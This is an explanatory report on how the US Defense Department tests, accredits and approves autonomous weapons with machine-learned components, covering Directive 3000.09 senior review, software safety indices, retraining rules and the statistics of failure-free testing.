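# Accrediting and Trusting US Military Autonomous Systems with Machine-Learned Components

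## What accreditation means and why learned components complicate it

Before the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since September 2025) lets its forces use a new weapon, officials must approve it based on written evidence of what the weapon does and how it can fail. Several of these approvals are called accreditation, which is an official's formal decision that a system, or a simulation used to test it, is acceptable for a stated use. The procedures were developed for software that engineers specify and inspect. The department now wants vehicles and weapons whose perception or decisions come from machine learning, in which developers fit a program's behavior to examples. Nobody writes down the rules that such a program ends up following, so the approving official has no complete description to check it against.

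A hypothetical loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, illustrates the difficulty. An operator launches it toward ground where she expects enemy armor. A recognizer gives each object in view of its downward-facing camera a score for "armored vehicle", and when a score passes a threshold, the munition dives. Nobody confirms the target after launch, so this is an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The example is plausible. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to reports of basic autonomy guiding drones in Ukraine.

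Autonomy and machine learning are separate, although people often conflate them. Autonomy is the task that the operator hands over. Machine learning is one way to build the component that performs it, and a designer could give the same authority to a munition that uses handwritten rules to compare heat outlines with stored templates. Learned components create new testing problems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, distinguishes them from handwritten AI, which it treats as ordinary software with the usual testing problems.

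### How a component learns

A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior developers fitted to data. The munition's recognizer comes from supervised learning, in which every example carries the right answer. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, set the task out formally. There is a training set of pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ), here an image and its label. There is a family of functions h_θ, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the model. Training looks for the θ that brings h_θ as close as possible to the true relation between images and labels. In the simplest form it minimizes an average penalty, or loss ℓ, over the n examples:

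θ̂ = arg min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( h_θ(xᵢ), uᵢ )

A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning that an inspector could check.

Developers collect, label and clean images, then set aside some, typically 10 to 30 percent, for a final test. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters using the rest, while the developers check results on a held-back portion and change settings such as the number of layers in the network. When the results stop improving, they usually train the model once more on everything except the test images, then score it on those. For operational testing, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for testers to keep another, independent test set that shares no items with the others, that the developers never see, and that includes conditions absent from training.

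The choice of loss deserves more attention than people outside the field tend to give it, because the loss is the training algorithm's only measure of a good answer. If the loss counts a missed tank and a bus mistaken for a tank as equally bad, training will give equal weight to avoiding each error, even if the commander would have preferred otherwise. Developers can also choose a loss that improves performance in the worst cases but somewhat reduces average performance.

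Delseny and colleagues distinguish three ways the result can fall short even with a sensible loss. The chosen family of functions may contain no good match for the truth (approximation error). The training images are only a sample of the world (estimation error). The search may stop at a solution that is not the best available (optimization error). A tester who watches the munition fly past a tank can see that it missed, but not which of these errors contributed.

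### Specified and learned software

Suppose the munition must not arm within 500 meters of its launcher. An engineer writes down that requirement, a programmer writes code to implement it, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to the code and back. Testers then measure code coverage, the share of the program their tests have run, and identify any branches the tests missed. Standards such as DO-178C, which certification authorities use for airborne software, rely on this kind of tracing and coverage measurement.

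None of it reveals much about the recognizer. No line of code or single parameter corresponds to "tank under a camouflage net". The code is a fairly short routine of multiplications and additions that runs almost in full for every image, so testing it on one photograph of an empty field yields nearly complete code coverage but no information about how it handles tanks. What the recognizer has learned is in its parameters, which came from the data. Delseny and colleagues likewise write that data essentially determine the behavior of a learned component, as instructions do for a classical one.

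Retraining makes this worse. Training is partly random, and the Department of Defense manual for operational testers warns that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. If the contractor adds a few thousand winter photographs and trains again, every parameter may change. The new version may be better in snow but miss a vehicle in the desert that the old one detected, because the developers cannot confine the change to winter the way a programmer confines a repair to one function. Test results for the old version are still evidence about the new one, but evaluators also have to judge how strong that evidence is.

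David Tate and David Sparrow, analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the department, trace the difference to the lack of a science for predicting how autonomous systems will perform. An engineer who designs a bridge knows before construction what load it will carry, and tests mainly to confirm that the builders followed the design. *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow 2018) points out that nobody can calculate how well an autonomous system will perform from its algorithm, training set and decision logic, so developers have to build it and find out. Large conventional programs also have more execution paths than anyone will ever test, but engineers can still reason about their written logic where testing stops.

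### What officials accredit

The word accreditation has its strictest meaning for simulations. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (Department of Defense, 2024) defines it as the official certification that a model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. If the munition's contractor builds a synthetic battlefield and runs the recognizer through it ten thousand times, an accreditation authority has to decide whether the battlefield is acceptable for that use. The record must identify the version and the intended use. Approval for a study of flight endurance does not cover a study of camouflaged tanks. Simulations for operational and live-fire testing have their own rules, in *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024).

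A second meaning comes from computer security. The department's former process for approving networked systems had "certification and accreditation" in its title, and older staff still use the phrase. The current term is authority to operate, the formal acceptance of a system's cybersecurity risk that lets it run on or connect to DoD networks. For the munition, that risk includes weaknesses in the control station, the data link and the protection of the model file. Machine learning adds the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training images so that the model fails in a way the attacker wants. An official who accepts these risks has not determined whether the recognizer can tell a tank from a tractor.

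Then there is the loose sense, in which people talk of accrediting the whole weapon and mean that it has all its approvals.

The test guidebook broadens the first meaning further. In it, the Department of Defense interprets the instruction on simulations as also calling for accreditation of learned models and the data behind them. The instruction does not contain the words "machine learning", and when the guidebook came out in February 2025, the department had issued no official guidance on how a program should comply for its data.

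No single certificate covers a learned component. Safety, cybersecurity, interoperability with other forces' equipment and airworthiness each have their own certification, and DoD Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials for certain autonomous weapons. Several authorities can therefore assess the same flaw under different names. One example is brittleness, the tendency of a model to change its answer sharply when the input changes very little. In the guidebook's comparison of certifications, brittleness concerns predictability for the safety and airworthiness authorities, unintended engagements for the senior reviewers, and reproducible results for those who accredit the model. The cybersecurity and interoperability columns have no entry for it. Tate and Sparrow had already described such certifications as the work of "stovepiped authorities", separate from both developers and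 testers. Even if each authority does its own job properly, it may be that no one has judged the recognizer as a whole.

### Verification, validation and the two kinds of testing

Every approval rests on two checks. Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, and validation establishes that it does what its users need in its real setting. The arming distance is easy to verify. It is less clear what to verify the recognizer against, because "recognize armored vehicles" does not settle whether a burned-out hull, a towed howitzer, or an ambulance on a tracked chassis counts. The people who labeled the photographs decided such cases one image at a time, so a good part of the specification exists only in their labels. Delseny and colleagues list specifiability among the main obstacles to certifying machine-learned components.

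One response is to apply the same checks to the data. In the guidebook's scheme, verification asks whether the images are suitable for training at all, with correct labels, enough examples and no tampering. Validation asks whether they represent the mission, including how often things occur and what they occur next to. Accreditation asks for which missions and tests the set could produce an appropriate model. (Vocabulary is a trap here. Developers call the images on which they tune a model the "validation set", and good results on it validate nothing in the department's sense.)

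Testing also comes in two kinds. Developmental testing finds and fixes faults while engineers are still building the system, and checks it against the contract and specification. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users, under conditions as close to combat as possible, to see whether they can accomplish the mission. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a committee's study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional sequence for aircraft, in which a system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing and one that passes is cleared for fielding. This sequence assumes that the design eventually stops changing. The committee judged that it fails for AI, which needs monitoring and retraining in service, and found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for integrating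 and testing AI capabilities.

Manual 5000.101 then took effect in December 2024, followed by the AI test guidebook in February 2025 and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) that September. The manual focuses on supervised learning, so it covers the munition's recognizer. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, but the department intends to add both when test procedures mature. The guidebooks are advisory, and the developmental test office says on an undated web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that its own formally approved policy is not yet available.

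### Operating envelope and distribution shift

Officials approve a weapon for a stated set of conditions, called its operating envelope, which covers the places, weather, targets and opponents it is approved for. An aircraft's envelope might be a range of altitudes and speeds and a list of permissible weather. Within that envelope, the aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can predict from physics where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. They can therefore test a limited number of points and infer what happens in between.

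With learned components, an official can no longer assume that a system that performs well under two test conditions will also perform well between them. The Department of Defense guidebook cautions testers that unacceptable performance may be scattered throughout the operating envelope rather than at its edges, with no theory to predict where. A munition might recognize a given tank at 800 meters and at 1,000 meters but miss it at 900, when a shadow falls across the turret. This problem is more basic than the statistical question of how many tests to run.

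Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a component and the data it encounters in use. If the two differ in ways that matter to the model, a good score on the developers' data is weak evidence of how the component will perform in battle. In a paper on assessing systems with learned components, Michael Smith and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories call the failure of training data to match the deployment environment a key limitation of machine learning. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, recommends statistical tests that compare the two sets of data before fielding. These tests need samples from the deployment environment, which mostly do not exist for a war that has not started. The National Academies committee took it as certain that deployed models will encounter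 conditions missing from their training data.

It is also hard to tell from the envelope when inputs have shifted away from the training data. Officials write the envelope in ordinary words, such as "desert, daylight, no heavy dust", but the recognizer responds to patterns of pixels. A new paint scheme on a target vehicle, or a wire cage welded over its turret against drones, may leave the munition well inside its written envelope but far outside its training data. An enemy who learns what the recognizer depends on can cause such a shift deliberately.

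### Trustworthiness and trust

A system is trustworthy if, within its envelope, it dependably does what it should and nothing it should not. Trust is people's attitude toward the system, and it can be higher or lower than the system merits. An operator may rely on a poor recognizer because it did well in a demonstration, or switch off a good one after a single odd result. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, and the guidebook treats it as something that design and training have to produce. Better user training can correct misplaced trust, but it cannot fix a recognizer that fails in snow.

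Carol Pomales and Elena Charnetzki of MITRE, a nonprofit that supports the department's developmental test office, focus on the system. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (2025), they want testing to be a process that starts at the beginning of the life cycle and shapes the product, while many people still think of it as a single event near the end. This is sensible for a component that keeps changing, but it also means that the approving official receives a lot of partial evidence about successive versions rather than one verdict on a finished product.

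That official faces the trust problem of justifying confidence in behavior that nobody fully specified. As Tate and Sparrow observe, the department asks for reasonable confidence, not proof, that unacceptable outcomes will not occur. But ordinary program management deals with identified risks that are reasonably likely, around 5 percent. Here the program has to show that catastrophic risks nobody has identified are extremely rare. It also has to persuade people outside the program office, who have less reason to want the system approved.

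Commanders already accept unspecified behavior from soldiers. Nobody demonstrates that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. A rifle's safety certificate covers burst barrels and burns, while screening and training deal with the soldier who carries it. Tate and Sparrow use this comparison, and it suggests that the munition is harder to accredit, because once the weapon picks its own targets, much of what screening and training used to prevent becomes a design requirement, and someone has to produce evidence that the design meets it. Unlike one soldier's bad judgment, a flaw in the recognizer is also present in every munition that carries the same model file.

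## The written requirements a system must satisfy

Before a unit can launch the imagined munition in combat, lawyers, safety engineers, network security officials and testers must each examine it, and then three of the most senior officials in the Department of Defense (DoD) must decide whether to approve it. DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), connects most of these steps. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The steps overlap in practice, and some happen twice, first on the plans and later on the finished weapon.

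### Legal review

Lawyers for the service that buys the munition review it in coordination with the department's General Counsel. The directive calls for a preliminary review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. Under the department's *Law of War Manual*, the lawyers consider whether a specific rule bans this type of weapon, whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate.

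The munition carries a conventional warhead, so the main legal difficulty is discrimination. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a military objective, and this munition relies largely on its recognizer for that. Before development, the lawyers have only a concept and a description of the intended use. For the second review, they need error rates from the testers for the places and targets in the operating envelope, because they cannot learn from design documents how often the recognizer confuses a tank with a tracked ambulance. Their conclusion applies only to the use they reviewed. The commander and the operator still have to judge whether a particular strike is lawful, and the directive requires them to use the weapon with appropriate care.

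### System safety and the degree of software control

System safety engineers look for ways the munition could unintentionally kill people or destroy property. The 2023 directive tells programs to follow Military Standard 882E, the department's standard for this work, which the 2012 version of the directive did not cite. For hardware, the standard combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, because engineers can seldom estimate how likely a given software function is to fail and have no useful history to work from.

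Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, cause permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in the hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cause people to miss days of work, and negligible ones do not.

Control has five categories. Software is "autonomous" if it controls hazardous hardware and nothing can detect a fault and step in before the accident. It is "semi-autonomous" if an independent safety mechanism has time to step in, which is not what the same word means in Directive 3000.09. It is "redundant fault tolerant" if someone or something else has to complete its command and independent backups exist. "Influential" software gives an operator information for a decision. The last category has no effect on safety. Together, severity and control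 give a software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets how much work the program must do, which the standard calls the level of rigor. At index 1, engineers analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further work.

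The munition's recognizer belongs at index 1 because it can cause a death and nobody can intervene once the dive begins. If the contractor adds a step in which the operator confirms each target, the program can argue that the recognizer is now "redundant fault tolerant" or "influential", which moves it to index 2 or 3 even though the model has not changed. The lighter requirement is reasonable only if the operator actually catches the recognizer's mistakes.

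Index 1 also requires analysis of code, which reveals very little about a learned component, while the standard's list of tasks doesn't include checking training data. A program can therefore do all the required work and still learn little about the recognizer. The standard treats any incomplete work as a risk, rated high at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. A named person must then accept that risk. Program managers can accept medium and low risks, but a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition executive.

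### Airworthiness and authority to operate

A loitering munition falls somewhere between an aircraft and a missile, so the program has to settle early which rules apply. If the munition counts as an aircraft, its service's airworthiness authority has to decide whether its configuration can fly safely within stated limits. The evidence is mostly engineering analysis and flight testing, covering areas including the structure, the engine, the flight controls and the response to a lost data link. The recognizer becomes relevant to airworthiness if a high score can put the munition into a dive, because a false alarm over friendly troops is then a flight safety problem as well as a targeting one.

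Assessors check the munition, its control station and its data link against a set of security controls and report the remaining weaknesses. An authorizing official then grants the authority to operate, grants it with conditions or refuses it. Directive 3000.09 also requires repeated cyber testing during development, to show that the weapon can survive an attack on its networks. It requires protection against tampering in proportion to what could happen if an unauthorized party interfered with the weapon. For the munition, that protection should guard against someone replacing the model file.

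### Developmental and operational testing

The directive's section on testing applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees operational testing. DOT&E's office is independent of the programs and reports to the Secretary and Congress. It approves the operational test plans of major programs and of others on its oversight list. If a cheap munition is not on that list, the service approves its own plan, but the same duty to test applies.

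Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must look for unanticipated emergent behavior, which nobody designed and which arises from interactions among the system's parts or with its surroundings. They must confirm that any AI is robust "according to design requirements", which helps only if those requirements include a measurable standard for robustness. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data.

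The 2023 text sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, though it makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as anticipated, and it defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected in 2023 that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than the "ensure" of the original directive. It is weaker, but no test program could have ensured that a learned component would work as anticipated. The more practical problem is that each approving official must decide how much confidence is sufficient.

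DoD Manual 5000.101 and the two 2025 guidebooks describe some of the method. The manual calls for a separate test set, so a program cannot rely on the contractor's own images as evidence. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems adds checks on training data, and the guidebook on autonomous systems extends the advice to autonomy, however it is built.

Directives, instructions and manuals are orders to the department's own staff, while guidebooks are advice. A program manager can ignore the guidebook's scheme for checking training images without breaking a rule, but must carry out realistic operational testing. If the munition's search pattern came from reinforcement learning, the directive would still require rigorous testing, but no binding text would specify how to do it, because the manual does not yet cover that technique. The department can rewrite or waive its orders because they are internal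 policy, and only Congress can impose requirements that the department cannot remove.

### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) created the senior review, in which top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 revision kept that structure but changed some of the details:

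| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approvers before fielding | The same three officials | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
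| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised local defense of crewed installations and platforms, but not against human targets | Supervised local defense of installations and platforms with people aboard, also by weapons sited elsewhere; supervised defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles; equipment targets only |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Any condition of the review except the legal review | The approvals and all their conditions |

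Formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start full-scale engineering, for a major program and after the preliminary design review for smaller ones. Fielding means placing the weapon in operational use, and the definition explicitly includes prototypes. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so troops may handle the munition for a long time before the second review.

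Before development, the three approvers must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The munition must finish its engagement within the time and area the operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. The design must also account for risks to people and things that are not targets, and minimize failures and their consequences. The approvers also check that the program has a test plan, a preliminary legal review and a plan for following the department's ethical principles for AI.

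Before fielding, the program must have demonstrated that the weapon, its controls and its training allow the required human judgment. Testing must have covered realistic conditions and enemy action as thoroughly as the possible consequences of a mistaken attack warrant. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use, which partly addresses distribution shift.

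A working group with members from policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and other offices supports the approvers. If a service asks, the group also advises it on whether a weapon needs the review.

The directive exempts four classes:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, firing only at equipment;
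- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

The munition fits none of them, because it attacks, it explodes, and nobody supervises it after launch. An operator's choice of "armored vehicles" does not make it semi-autonomous, because the directive's definition of a specific target group excludes general classes and even particular models of tank. With a confirmation step, it would qualify only if the program removed the unsupervised mode or never intended anyone to use it.

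The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons.

The exemptions currently matter most for counter-drone weapons. A supervised interceptor that protects a staffed base from incoming drones needs no senior review, so it depends on testing and the ordinary approvals. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up these steps for counter-drone systems only. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information, and that a new department-wide process should cut the time to get an authority to operate to days or weeks for tested systems. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless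 a material change creates new risk. If retraining an interceptor's learned recognizer does not count as a material change, the services may not repeat the review after retraining. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected copy of the memo sends completed legal reviews to the General Counsel through the counter-drone task force's legal advisor and drops a sentence about a separate "fielding review".

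### The waiver and Congress

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who sign at one stage or the other may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver covers both approvals and everything the approvers would have verified, but not the directive's section on testing. Its effect on the legal review is less clear, because the 2012 text expressly exempted that review from a waiver and the 2023 text does not. Another paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of all these weapons, so they would have to do so even under a waiver, but the senior officials would no longer have to check that they had.

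Section 1061 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the system and the expected duration. The department does not need Congress's approval for a waiver, and Congress may learn of one only after the weapon is in use.

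### Retraining after approval

The 2012 directive required a regression test of the software after any change that followed initial operational testing. Regression tests repeat earlier tests to see whether the change broke something that used to work. The 2023 directive still requires testing after changes, but by the best means the department has available instead of a regression test, and it gives DOT&E more say over how much testing follows. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), in summarizing the rule, gives machine learning as an example of what could change a system and require new testing. The directive does not mention learning at that point, though its wording is broad enough to cover it.

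Parts of the rule suit conventional software better than machine-learned components. Testers have to identify new "operating states" and changes in how the weapon moves between them. The munition might have states for searching, tracking and diving. Retraining the recognizer on winter photographs adds no states or paths between them, but it changes which objects send the munition from searching to diving. A tester who worked only from the list of states would miss this change. The tests required for any change would catch it, provided that DOT&E or the service requires more than a check that the software still runs.

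Two of the directive's demands are also in tension. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon rapidly, but testers must confirm after each change that its critical safety features still work. If a fleet's model kept learning in service, every update would require this testing, so in practice the program would have to freeze the model between tested releases.

A system needs a new senior review at both stages when its algorithm, mission, environment, target set or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from what the officials approved that the system falls outside the scope of their approval. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". Adding supply trucks to the munition's targets would surely require a new review. Retraining it to recognize vehicles despite the wire cages that crews weld over their turrets is harder to classify, because this changes the algorithm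 and responds to a new countermeasure but leaves the mission the same.

Evaluators can't judge any of this without knowing what changed. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed a software instruction on August 31, 2026, that helps a little. It took effect on September 8 and requires software efforts to keep a record of "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record joins a package of evidence about the software, much like the list of components suppliers already provide. Developers must also treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety.

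If the contractor's programmers used a coding assistant to write the munition's arming logic, the record would have to name the assistant. The rule does not expressly cover the recognizer, which is a model inside the weapon and not a tool for writing or testing its code. Directive 3000.09 applies more clearly to the recognizer's training images, because it requires data sources that the relevant personnel can audit.

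### What the public knows of the review's use

No weapon seems to have gone through the senior review in its first decade. A department spokesperson stated in March 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. The United States did have autonomous weapons during this period. The Navy's Aegis and Phalanx defenses had been able to fire on incoming threats for decades, but supervised defense of a crewed ship is exempt from the review.

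After the 2023 revision, the department stopped answering questions about its reviews of particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials responded to months of questions by saying they could not comment on any particular weapon's review. However, an unnamed senior expert said in August 2023, "We have started that process." This is the best public evidence that any weapon has entered the review, but it does not show which weapon or how far it got.

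To get a fuller account, Congress used the defense act for fiscal year 2025 to require an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the bill required the reports to cover approved systems, waivers and their dates, systems under review and systems that failed to win approval. The reports go to the defense committees in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, but no public copy had been found by early December 2026.

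The directive may be about to change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated text had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one. A Tech Jacks Solutions page online by June 8 described the update as confirmed, but it carried a note to verify this, and three days after the order is implausibly soon. The department could have revised the directive without publishing it, since the law requires the Secretary to notify only the defense committees of changes, within 30 days.

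### Disputes over definitions and exemptions

Close readers of the 2023 revision disagreed more about its purpose than its content. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal more easily. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, thought it clarified who decides what and made few substantial changes. Both can be right, because a program manager who knows what to submit, and to whom, is more likely to start the process.

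Human Rights Watch mainly criticized the directive for not prohibiting any autonomous weapon outright, even one that targets people, and so falling short of the treaty the group wants. It accepted that the exemption for defense against equipment may be legitimate, but objected that officials can waive the senior review in urgent cases and that outsiders cannot see how the department applies it. It also argued that the revision narrowed "unintended engagement" to attacks on the wrong target, leaving out accidental harm near the intended target. An official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term. The 2023 definition supports the department, since it expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

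Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review, as the department's defenders point out. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* adds that the directive never banned autonomous weapons or required a "human in the loop", so critics should not read an exemption as a breach of some wider prohibition. Both points are fair, but the service that wants the weapon makes the first judgment on whether it is exempt, and the working group advises only on request. The directive does call for a written record of that judgment before development and again before fielding, which a later auditor can examine.

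The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is harder to apply, because it depends on intended use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that they need an operator's decision to strike. By that account, procedure and design choices make the weapon semi-autonomous. For such cases, the 2012 directive required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that it would not pick new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 exemption does not state this requirement. It relies on the rule that the weapon must have no mode meant for autonomous use, and on a separate order to combatant commanders not to use or modify exempt weapons outside the exempt uses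 without approval.

Just Security also faults the definition of a specific target group for leaving its limits unclear. The article suggests that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad, but the directive's text already excludes it. Its better example is a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm now hunts them one by one, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group that the operator selected or is selecting targets itself, which would require senior review. Recognition testing would not settle the matter, because a recognizer trained on tanks cannot distinguish those in the original formation from others nearby.

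CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the munition, while programs that combine sensor data and assign targets to many drones may soon select and engage targets in the directive's sense. The paper proposes extending the definition to any software agent that can do this. The existing wording could arguably cover such software already, because it depends on what a weapon system does, not what it consists of. For now, though, most such software presents options to a person, and the directive lists cuing and prioritizing targets among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. Such a program would therefore be exempt from the senior review even if officials treated it as part of a weapon system.

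The central term, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also the least definite. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defends the vagueness by arguing that the right level differs between weapons, missions and even functions of one weapon. That is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both a ship's missile defenses and a loitering munition. But the program must demonstrate this judgment before fielding, so testers need something they can measure. For the munition, this might be whether trained operators can predict what it will attack in the area they have assigned to it. The testers will then have to persuade three senior officials that their measure is the right one.

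## How much testing would be enough: the statistical argument

Directive 3000.09 calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, but gives no number. Statistics can supply one in simple cases. Suppose testers count a failure whenever the imagined loitering munition dives at something other than a valid target, and want to show that this happens on fewer than 1 flight in 100. The simplest plan is to fly it many times and accept it only if it never fails.

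### Counting clean trials

Let p be the true chance of failure on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers need n to be large enough that a munition with a failure rate of p or worse would get through cleanly no more than 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, n is 299, and for 1 in 1,000, it is 2,995. When p is small, n is close to 3/p, so showing that the failure rate is one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many flights. The "95 percent confidence" means that the plan would pass a bad munition at most 5 percent of the time, not that this munition has a 95 percent probability of being good.

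The plan can also reject good munitions. A munition that fails on 1 flight in 1,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed rate, has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 flights. The testers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then they need 473 flights to support the same claim.

Each flight may use up a munition and a target vehicle, so a program might afford only 30. Solving the formula for the failure rate gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent. After 30 flawless flights, the testers still can't rule out a weapon that attacks the wrong thing almost 1 time in 10.

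Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago, with much lower target failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that classical methods require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software. A common target for critical functions on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about fault-tolerant software, which runs separately programmed versions side by side on the assumption that they fail independently.

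Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that, however long a system has run without failing, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about even if engineers have no other evidence about it. After 30 flights without a failure, for example, the chance of completing the next 30 without one is roughly even.

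According to these papers, testing alone cannot demonstrate extreme reliability, but more modest claims are still possible. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He adds that standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, so a program that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

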